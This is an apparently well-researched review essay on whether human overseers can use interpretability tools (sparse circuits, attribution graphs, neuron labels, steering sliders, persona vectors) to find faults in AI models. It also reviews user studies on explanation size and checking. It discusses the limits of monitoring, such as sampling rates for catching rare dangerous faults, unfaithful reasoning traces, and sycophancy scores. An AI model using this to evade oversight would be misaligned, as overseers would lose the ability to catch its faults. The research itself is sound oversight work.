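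A count of an explanation's parts is informative only if the parts are about equally hard to understand. Twenty-six heads aren't necessarily less to read than a graph of 55 features, because a head contains thousands of adjustable numbers and may do something else in other sentences, whereas a feature is meant to represent one concept.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make both circuits and their parts small. They trained models on Python code and forced nearly all the connections to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part the model didn't need for it. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

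One circuit determines whether quoted text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The correct number depends on whether the list sits inside another list, but the model uses a shortcut. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far:

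$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $b_i$ can be thought of as 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. If $d$ exceeds a threshold, the model closes two brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens gives $d = 0.1$, and the model correctly closes both. If the same list runs to 80 tokens, $d$ falls to 0.025 and the model closes only one.

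Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model did make it on long lists. They also produced the opposite mistake by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long lists also caused the first mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that reading a circuit can be useful to an overseer, because it revealed a fault that a person could then look for in other models.

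Each circuit took about a researcher-day to interpret, including time to remove leftover parts and run experiments to check the descriptions. The result was an explanation of a whole task. But the researchers who interpreted the circuits had also designed the method, and they chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple. The harder circuits are less tidy. For example, the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and further parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217.

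Sparse models are also a poor substitute for the ones people use, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues are experimenting with linking sparse models to ordinary ones to help explain the ordinary ones. But they expect that, even with this technique, complex behaviour in more capable models would involve extremely large circuits, which might need automated interpretation.

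### One specialist's year

Suppose a specialist can read an attribution graph in one to two hours, which is faster than Anthropic's estimate. In 1,600 working hours, they would read 800 to 1,600 graphs. Each graph explains one token, so reading a graph for every token in a 300-token reply (a few paragraphs) would take 300 to 600 hours, or between two and five months of work.

A service that sends a million such replies a day produces 300 million tokens. Even at one hour per graph, 187,500 specialists would need a year to read one day's output.

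Of course, nobody would want an explanation of every comma. A more sensible plan is to take a random sample of replies and read one graph for each, at the token that matters most. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 has a dangerous fault, that the specialist always picks the right token, and that they always recognise the fault in the graph. The chance of finding at least one case in a year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1600} \approx 0.15$$

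If only a quarter of the graphs are informative, the specialist has 400 to work with and the chance falls to about 4%. Meanwhile the service sends about 100 faulty replies every day. Apart from the random sampling, these assumptions all favor the specialist.

How the replies are chosen matters a great deal. If an automated filter that needs little compute could select replies of which one in 100 has the fault, 1,600 graphs would include about 16 cases, and perhaps four of those would have informative graphs. Reading graphs therefore seems better suited to investigating a suspicion than to looking for unknown problems. The main weakness of this approach is that the filter may miss a kind of fault that nobody thought to include.

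A specialist can also save time by studying mechanisms that many replies share, as Gao and colleagues did with brackets. The time saved depends on how many distinct mechanisms a large model has, which nobody knows.

### Legible neurons

All of this would be easier if people could read a model's own neurons instead of needing a transcoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable. The usual objection is that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Cammarata helped establish that view, but now argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence.

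Part of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. It has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which seemed to show that the network was packing unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. He also retrained the model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but he could easily interpret 99–100% of those in the last layer of the new version.

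His main example among language models is Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately and calls them poles. From preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

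Cammarata attributes many of the remaining odd combinations to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it did two unrelated jobs. He cautions that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

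*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides some support for this view. It reports that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once to a model's internal activity.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that three other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think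 it changes the big picture much.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that a person can label. A label describes when a neuron is active but doesn't explain how it combines with thousands of others to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Even one token involves a large number of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that publishes as inneratom-ai measured this number in 23 open models. For each token, they kept the most active neurons, set the others to zero, and checked how much worse the model's predictions became. They allowed the prediction error to rise by 2.9%, a figure from a technical paper by Cammarata's colleagues.

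In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has far more neurons in total. The number needed per token also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, by amounts ranging from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

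At ten seconds per label, reading 286,000 neurons would take almost 800 hours, or half of the specialist's year. If 2–4% of them were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, 5,700 to 11,400 of the neurons behind a single token would be unexplained, and any of them could matter.

These figures overstate how much an overseer needs to read. Many of the neurons presumably handle grammar and other routine work, and a question about one behaviour may involve only a small circuit. Keeping the most active neurons is also a crude way to find the ones that matter. According to inneratom-ai, earlier work by Transluce, an AI research organisation, showed that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful.

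However, more legible neurons don't necessarily mean less to read. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had many neurons for specific kinds of car. Each of those is easy to label, but there are more of them to keep track of with the same limited working memory.

Legible neurons would still help overseers considerably. They belong to the model itself, so a reader wouldn't have to allow for the flaws of a replacement model. The remaining problem is finding the few neurons relevant to a particular question. Shone and Dunlap leave this to a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, which chooses neurons using information such as the passages that activate them most. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers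 trained on labelled examples.

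## What happens to understanding when an explanation grows?

Reading every label behind a single token could take a specialist half a year. A large explanation may also lead the reader to make more mistakes, remember less, or give up on checking. Researchers have studied these effects by varying the size or form of an explanation and measuring how well people answer questions about it.

The earlier explanations in these experiments describe simple models through rules, formulas or charts, and most of those from 2026 are passages of reasoning written by language models. None is a circuit, but the researchers could control what people read and knew the right answer to every question.

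### Reading time and accuracy

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could answer from experience. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables for an alien that is grumpy when it rains. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one the researchers supplied, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the recommendation. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions.

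Each extra line in a set of rules added only about one second to the time for a correct answer, so ten lines took roughly nine seconds more than two. Each new concept added about six seconds. These concepts were combinations of conditions, such as being both grumpy and sleepy, that more than one rule relied on. Lage and colleagues call them cognitive chunks, though they aren't yet chunks in Miller's sense, because the reader is seeing them for the first time.

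People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer when the rules referred to combinations by names defined at the top than when the rules spelled the combinations out. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suspect that the definitions made the text harder to scan.

An unfamiliar name for a supernode helps only if it saves more time than it takes to learn. In the alien experiment, names could save little time because the rules used each one only twice and the next question was about a different alien. An overseer who saw the same supernode in a hundred graphs might well save time overall.

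None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably made up for the added complexity by taking more time. The result fits the cake problems, where doubling the number of bars made students slower but no less accurate. But ten lines is not a long explanation, and in an earlier version of the experiment, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), accuracy tended to fall as explanations got longer.

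The kind of question had a clearer effect. People were less accurate on questions about a changed fact than on simple predictions. In the experiment on length, questions about a changed fact also took them 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer. An overseer who asks what a model would answer if "Oakland" replaced "Dallas" is asking this harder kind of question.

People using a list of rules mainly have to find the line that applies. Running a whole model by hand is more demanding. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked people to do this with three kinds of small model. In a decision tree, the reader follows a series of yes-or-no branches. In a logistic regression, the reader multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The neural networks were tiny but required similar arithmetic for several units in turn.

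Participants first worked out the model's answer, with blanks to fill in for each step of the arithmetic. Then the researchers changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. People could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time on each question and about a quarter of the time on both. These are the results for 930 people:

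| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For neural networks, people's scores on changed inputs were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, even though many of them had just calculated the network's output correctly. Someone can evidently carry out every step of a mechanism and still have little idea what it would do with a different input.

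Slack and colleagues measured the size of each task by counting operations, meaning single comparisons or arithmetic steps. The same tree could require 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. For trees, accuracy fell as the count rose. One likely reason is that small slips accumulate. If a reader gets each step right with probability $p$, and any slip spoils the result, the chance of a correct result after $n$ steps is

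$$p^n$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right is 84% after 17 steps, 72% after 32 and 37% after 100. This underestimates the chance of a correct answer in this experiment, because a yes-or-no answer can still be right after a small arithmetic error.

Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with more than about 100 operations. But only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty may come from the kind of model rather than its size. Accuracy showed no clear trend with size within either the neural networks or the logistic regressions. Some people took more than half an hour to work through a single network, which few would do without being paid.

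### Remembering an explanation and using it

The explanation that people remember best may not be the one that helps them most. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of displaying models that predict house prices. The simplest was a bar chart with a single weight for each input. The fullest had a curve for each input, showing how the predicted price changed across that input's range. A hybrid kept curves for the inputs where the shape mattered most and used bars for the rest.

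Of the 1,858 people who attempted the study, 398 passed a chart-reading test. They studied one display for as long as they liked and then redrew parts of it from memory. Finally, with the display back on the screen, they worked out how much the price would change if one input changed by a given amount.

People took longest to read the full set of curves and redrew it least accurately. But when they could see the display again, their calculation errors were smallest with the curves and largest with the bars. A reader can take the answer almost directly from a curve, whereas a bar gives only a multiplier. One participant complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math". The hybrid was as quick to read and as easy to recall as the bars, and its users' calculation errors fell between those of the other two groups.

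Someone choosing a display by a memory test would therefore have rejected the one that is most useful when it stays on the screen, as it usually can for overseers. Ratings of mental effort would not have identified it either, because people rated all three displays about equally demanding.

Abdul and colleagues also tried to measure cognitive load in visual chunks, counting one for each stretch of a curve between turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. They compared these counts with the reading times of 305 other people. Reading time increased with the number of curves, but for a given number of curves, more chunks went with slightly *shorter* times. The two counts were closely correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. Their formula, which also included the reader's age and accuracy of recall, explained 34% of the variation in the logarithm of reading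 time. It is a useful rough guide to which displays take longer to read, but it doesn't measure how much a person can understand.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) found another difference between reading an explanation and remembering it. Its 340 participants each made 40 predictions about how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, sometimes with an explanation in view and sometimes from memory. One group saw decision trees, one saw weights and one saw a mixture of the two.

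The explanations were either trees with two or three levels of branches or formulas with three or six weights. Size made no significant difference to accuracy, but form did. On mushrooms, with the explanation in view, people with a tree correctly predicted 78.7% of the AI's answers, compared with 65.6% for people with weights. The relationships in the mushroom data were less linear, which suits a tree. On wines, working from memory, people who had learned the weights did better, predicting 72.3% correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who had learned a tree.

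People who had learned a decision tree did 11 to 15 percentage points worse from memory than with the tree in view. For people who had learned weights, working from memory made no significant difference. Interviews with 24 other participants suggest why. Some readers of weights ignored the numbers and remembered only which properties pushed towards which answer. A tree is harder to simplify this way, because a reader who misremembers one threshold may follow the wrong branch.

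In a second session, participants tried to alter one property of a wine or mushroom so that the AI's answer would change. With wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. Some of the failures were due to the explanations rather than the readers. The explanations agreed with the AI on 90% of the items but often misplaced the point at which its answer changed, so someone could follow the tree correctly, move a value just past its threshold, and still fail. A circuit could mislead an overseer in the same way if it matched the model on ordinary prompts but not on prompts near the point where the model's behaviour changes.

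### Written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before or alongside an answer. This text may not reflect what caused the answer, so checking it isn't the same as checking the mechanism. But researchers can use it to test people on explanations closer to what users of current AI systems read.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 working adults GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions and asked whether each answer was correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the final conclusion but left the reasoning intact. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium-length ones and 31% in long ones. These are poor results, since random guessing would catch half.

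The evidence for an ideal length is weak, though the figures seem to point to one. The researchers did not write short, medium and long versions of the same answer. They had only two or three wrong answers of each length, seven in all, so one or two easy questions could have produced the peak at medium length. The confidence intervals are also wide, at 36–71% for medium answers and 13–42% for short ones. Even the long answers had no more than 150 words.

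Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a format designed to reduce extraneous load, the part of cognitive load that comes from how information is presented. Each step restates the facts it needs, so the reader can check it separately, and clicking on a step highlights the earlier ones it depends on. Partly because of this restating, the model's output was about three times as long as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, though some of the extra length was formatting code.

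Eighty people each checked four solutions to maths word problems, two right and two wrong. Those with the new format rated it easier to use than the others rated ordinary text (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for readers of ordinary text. That difference isn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the new format improved accuracy, despite its higher ratings. Of the 37 people with the new format, 13 correctly recognised at least one mistake, against 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure.

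*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) also found that structure and preference diverged in a trial of six formats. The researchers used GPT-5 to produce solutions to arithmetic, factual and logical problems, and planted a single error in some of them. Fifty participants tried to find the faulty step or recognise that there wasn't one.

| Format | Overall favourite | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
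|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

More people chose the plan as their overall favourite than any other format, but it was among the worst for finding errors. Plain text did best on both measures. Readers of subproblems, although also a structured format, located nearly as many errors as readers of plain text. Participants most often named subproblems as the best format for locating errors, which was a reasonable choice, but people using it also saw errors where there were none.

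These percentages come from small samples. Each participant checked one problem in all six formats, so each format received at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and faulty solutions. Two mistakes in 26 would give a false-alarm rate of 7.7%, and five in 24 would give 20.8%. The gap between locating 95.5% of errors and locating 57.1% is harder to attribute to chance, even with about two dozen judgments on each side.

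Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, no format scored above 0.37. The template format, one of the most structured, scored 0.11. These solutions averaged fewer than four steps. Since readers disagreed about what mattered even in such short explanations, two overseers may well draw different conclusions from the same attribution graph.

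### When people bother to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) offers one account of why explanations so often fail to help. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of each option against the benefit of getting the answer right. People then use an explanation when it makes checking easy enough compared with doing the task themselves.

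Their experiments measured overreliance, which here means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. On harder tasks, people who saw explanations used them and overrelied less often than people who saw only the AI's answers. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. A bonus for correct work reduced overreliance. People would also give up some of their payment for an AI with clearer explanations.

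Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a similar trade-off into a computer model of the reader. The simulated reader chooses among strategies, such as following a tree or estimating the effects of the weights, by comparing their values:

$$V = U - \gamma T$$

Here $U$ is the probability that the strategy gives the right answer, $T$ is the time it takes in seconds, and $\gamma$ is how much accuracy the reader would give up to save one second. Suppose using the weights takes 11 seconds and is right 75% of the time, while following the tree takes 9 seconds and is right 73% of the time. A reader who would give up more than one percentage point of accuracy to save a second will follow the tree. On wines, when both forms of explanation were available, the simulated readers favoured the tree because it was about two seconds faster, although the weights gave slightly better answers.

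After Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the model to each participant, its accuracy on the prediction task was typically within about two percentage points of the human average in each condition. This match shows that a trade-off between time and accuracy can describe the results. It is weaker evidence about how new people would behave, because the researchers compared the model with the same participants they had fitted it to.

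The cost-benefit account fits Schröppel's experiment well. Most adults can solve a school maths problem themselves, so a long explanation saves them little work. An overseer may be unable to do the AI's task, in which case even a difficult explanation could be worth reading. Overseers also have more at stake than an online participant who earns a few dollars, which should make them check more carefully. But if a graph takes hours to understand and a colleague's summary takes a minute, the account predicts that many overseers will rely on the summary.

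If people skip checking because it isn't worth the effort, higher stakes and shorter explanations should improve their decisions, but higher stakes won't help much if people can't relate enough parts of an explanation at once. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue only that overreliance is partly a choice.

The apartment experiments suggest another possibility, that readers don't know where to look. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible formula overloaded people with information, but a short note undid most of the harm.

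Adding detail to an explanation can cause problems for professionals too. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images in five rounds. The first round had no AI. The second showed the AI's diagnosis, and later rounds added the probability of each diagnosis, then the location of the suspected tumour, then areas of high and low confidence within it. Some of these additions increased the clinicians' stress. High confidence scores made them trust the AI more, but also led them to rely on it too much and lowered their diagnostic accuracy. When the scores were low, they took longer and agreed with the AI less.

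Every clinician completed the rounds in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences between them. Still, the effect of the confidence scores fits the cost-benefit account. A single number takes almost no effort to use, and some clinicians may have treated a high score as a reason not to examine the image closely.

### From rules and charts to circuits

The reading times from these experiments do not apply directly to circuits. At six seconds per new concept, a reader would get through an attribution graph of 55 nodes in five and a half minutes, but Anthropic estimated a few hours. Much of the difference is work that Lage and colleagues had already done for their participants by defining every concept correctly and providing rules that completely explained how the recommendations worked. A reader of an attribution graph has to find out what the features mean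 and allow for the error terms.

Comparisons between kinds of question are more likely to carry over to overseers. People found it harder to reason about a changed input than to predict an output, whether they were working with alien rules, neural networks or wine classifiers. These tasks have little in common except that the reader has to trace the effects of a change, as an overseer does with a circuit.

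Long reasoning traces can run to more than a hundred steps, which makes them closer to circuits in size. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. Several found long traces overwhelming, and four said they struggled to connect premises to conclusions. The researchers then built a display that draws the steps as nodes with links from premises to conclusions, much like an attribution graph.

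In case studies and interviews with sixteen people, the display seemed to help people understand traces and find errors. But the display also flags suspected errors automatically, so its benefit may come from the flags as much as the diagram. Given Lim and colleagues' results, readers' approval of a structured display also isn't strong evidence that they check better with it.

Faults are also much rarer in an overseer's work than in these experiments. In Schröppel's study, half of the solutions were wrong, and people knew that they were looking for mistakes. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 solutions, ten of them faulty, with the same accuracy as the participants in the trial of six formats. They would locate nine or ten of the faults and raise about 76 false alarms with plain text, but locate about nine and raise more than 200 false alarms with subproblems. A difference in false alarms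 that looks modest in a small experiment could therefore take up most of an overseer's time.

A direct test of size would give different groups of readers the same attribution graph at different levels of pruning and ask them all the same question about a changed prompt. The acronym graph from *Circuit Tracing* would suit this, because it already comes in four sizes. The smallest should be the easiest to follow, but it leaves out the most. Readers might therefore do best with a mid-sized graph, and the best size could well differ between someone predicting the model's answer and someone looking for a hidden fault.

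## Do people judge a model better when they see its internals?

Nobody seems to have published such a trial. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) addresses the readability of these graphs but doesn't measure it with human readers. Patel and colleagues gave feature descriptions to a language model, which grouped the features into supernodes. These groups scored as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability. The model produced a supernode for the intermediate step on 97 of 100 prompts about capitals that, like the Dallas prompt, require one. The researchers then annotated 1,000 graphs this way and had a language model flag the interesting ones for human review. This could spare an overseer many hours of labelling, but it doesn't show that someone who reads the annotated graphs understands the model.

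Other researchers have shown people smaller pieces of a model's internals and recorded what people did with them. Most of these studies are small and several have no comparison group, so they are more useful for identifying the mistakes people make than for measuring how much the internals help.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

The earliest experiments used image-recognition models. A unit in such a model is a neuron, or a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. To describe a unit, researchers show images that activate it strongly. These are either photographs or feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that software adjusts step by step to maximise the unit's activity. Synthetic images seem to have an advantage, because a photograph of a dog on grass doesn't show whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass.

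*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether that advantage is real in InceptionV1, the model with the neuron for cats and cars. Participants saw example images for one unit, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with example photographs. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

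More detail helped in this task. In a second experiment, people chose correctly 73% of the time when they saw a single example photograph, and 91% of the time when they saw nine that strongly activated the unit and nine that barely activated it. People can compare each example with the new photographs separately, so extra examples add little to what they must hold in mind at once. People with experience of such models did no better than laypeople.

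Borowski and colleagues made the choice as easy as possible by picking new photographs from the two extremes of the unit's activity. An overseer is more likely to ask what causes the activity. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) reports an experiment in which people predicted how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activity. They were right 60% of the time without any visualisations and 68% of the time with synthetic ones. The synthetic visualisations had no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives. The gain of eight points is much smaller than the gain of more than thirty on Borowski's easier task, although the tasks differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

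Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the easier task with over 1,900 people and 767 units from nine models. The largest model had 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1, and some models were trained on 400 million images while others were trained on one million. Neither more parameters nor more training images made the units easier to predict. People scored about 80% with photographs on all nine models, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, the oldest. Accuracy fell dramatically when the task was made harder, so people can score 80% on extreme examples with only a vague idea of what a unit does. Cammarata's much higher figures for legible neurons come from his own reading of them, which is a different test from asking strangers to predict their activity.

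### Searching and checking features

An overseer of a language model usually starts from a list of features. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for searching such lists. The user types a concept and gets the features whose labels match it most closely. They can then read passages that activate a feature, test it on new text, or strengthen or weaken it to see how the model's writing changes.

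In a study by Li and colleagues, twelve computer science students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their own choice. On average, they rated every part of the interface above 4 out of 5. The study had no comparison group and didn't report whether the students chose the right features, so the ratings, like people's preferences among reasoning formats, provide little evidence about accuracy.

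In one of their worked examples, a user examining a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics" noticed that it was highly active on a passage about a factory. The feature mostly detected the word "plant", which someone who had read only the label would have missed.

Short passages can mislead too. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five PhD students half an hour with a tool for exploring a model that sorts news articles by topic. The students liked the tool but had trouble reproducing some features' behaviour on text they entered themselves. One reason is that the rest of an article can affect a feature's activity, so the same few words may produce a different result on their own. Some students also found features that were active on many misclassified articles, but they couldn't tell from the snippets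 whether the model was wrong or the dataset had mislabelled the articles. They needed to read the full articles to find out, and more detail about the model would not have helped.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring people's judgment. Language models had written explanations for 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B, and three specialists checked some of them. When an explanation was wrong, the specialists had to decide whether it had missed a pattern or the feature had no coherent pattern to explain. They also looked for pairs of features that divided one concept arbitrarily, as with the feature for words starting with S that missed "short". In one such pair, each explanation was accurate on its own, and a specialist saw the problem only by comparing the two.

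Each specialist made between 138 and 168 judgments in about two hours, or 40 to 55 seconds per judgment. The earlier reading-time estimates used ten seconds per label, so checking labels takes roughly five times as long as reading them.

Software then extended each specialist's judgments to the features they hadn't inspected. Kim and colleagues compared the results with those of an automated rule that used only numerical scores. They checked both against one researcher's careful labels for 233 features, made with help from a language model. Of the features that researcher had labelled as having no coherent pattern, the rule identified only 10% and approved the explanations of most of the rest. The specialists' extended judgments identified 67–87% of them, but also rejected more of the good explanations than the rule did.

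On a scale from 0 to 1 that counts every category equally, the specialists' judgments of features they had inspected themselves scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the software's extensions of those judgments scored 0.23 to 0.29. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software, because the 233 features included many that the system had picked out as difficult. Still, it suggests that an overseer can't inspect a hundred features and trust software to apply the same judgment to the other sixteen thousand.

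The order in which people read the evidence may also matter. One specialist read the language models' explanations before the passages and later reversed three judgments. In one case the explanations suggested the concept "missing". The specialist searched the passages for it, found few matches and marked the explanations as faulty, then realised that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea. The other two specialists formed their own view of the passages first and did not have this problem. Three specialists are too few to establish a rule, but reading the passages first takes an overseer no extra effort.

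### Changing a feature to see what happens

Lists and passages show when a feature is active. To find out what it does to the output, someone has to change it. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they tried this on CLIP, a model that measures how well images match text. Their interface ranked sparse autoencoder features by their estimated contribution to a prediction:

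$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, $y$ is the model's score for the predicted label, and the fraction is how fast the score changes as the activity changes. If a feature has an activity of 3 and each extra unit raises the score by 2, its estimated contribution is 6. This estimate assumes that the rate stays the same all the way down to zero, which it may not. A slider let participants check by replacing the activity with

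$$a_j' = a_j(1 + m)$$

where $m = -1$ switches the feature off, 0 leaves it alone and 1 doubles it. Adjusting features in this way is called steering.

Participants worked on two faults. In the first, words written across a photograph caused CLIP to misclassify it. In the second, CLIP associated women with lower-status jobs. Participants first had only the ranked features and example images, and then the slider as well.

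Seven of the eight participants recognised the problem with the written words, and all eight recognised the gender bias. Everyone corrected both with the slider. One participant suppressed the features for text and then strengthened those for bananas. The model's confidence in "zebra" fell from 72% to 11%, and its confidence in "banana" rose to 80%.

People could make such corrections without understanding them. One participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the feature responsible. Only one of the eight participants understood how the slider worked. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and another thought it retrained the model. An overseer who believes they have changed the weights may think they have repaired the model when they have only changed its answer for one image.

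Steering did seem to give people better reasons for their conclusions. Before using the slider, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they found them plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Five also pointed out, without being asked, limits to what they had shown. Some worried that changing one feature might alter others, or that a correction for one image might not carry over to the next.

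None of this shows that steering makes people better at finding faults. Everyone used the slider after studying the same images without it, so practice could explain some of the change. The screen showed the correct label, and the writing on the photograph was easy to see. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that a 100% success rate leaves no room to detect differences, and one participant asked for a case they couldn't have worked out alone. Specialist teams that audit a model for unknown faults face a much harder task.

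### A trial with a comparison group

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested whether people could anticipate the personality their instructions would give a chatbot, and whether a chart of the model's internal activity would help. They asked 80 Americans, recruited online, to each design an emotional-support chatbot by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions that set its behaviour before a conversation starts. They compared participants who saw the chart with those who didn't.

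The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The chart covered eight traits and their opposites, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or sycophantic and honest. To measure empathy, the researchers had a language model write five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. Llama responded to every situation under each prompt, producing 400 responses. Another language model rated how empathetic each response was, and the researchers discarded those that didn't show the intended behaviour. They averaged Llama's activations separately over the remaining empathetic and unempathetic responses, then subtracted the unempathetic average from the empathetic one. The result is a persona vector, the direction in which the activations move as the responses become more empathetic.

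To score a participant's system prompt, the software takes the activations $\mathbf{a}$ at its last token and measures how far they extend in the direction of the persona vector $\mathbf{b}$:

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If $\mathbf{a} = (3, 4)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (2, 0)$, then $s = 6/2 = 3$. The software divides this by the highest score that the researchers obtained from prompts written to be as empathetic as possible. If that highest score was 10, the chart shows 30% for "empathetic" and zero for "unempathetic". A negative score counts towards the opposite trait. The chatbot doesn't have to write anything first, so people can use the chart as a warning before they start a conversation.

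Some traits were easier to measure than others. The researchers generated prompts meant to express each trait at one of five levels and checked how well the scores followed the levels. The level explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity. It explained just over half for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination (the tendency to make things up), and an overseer would care more about these two traits than about humour.

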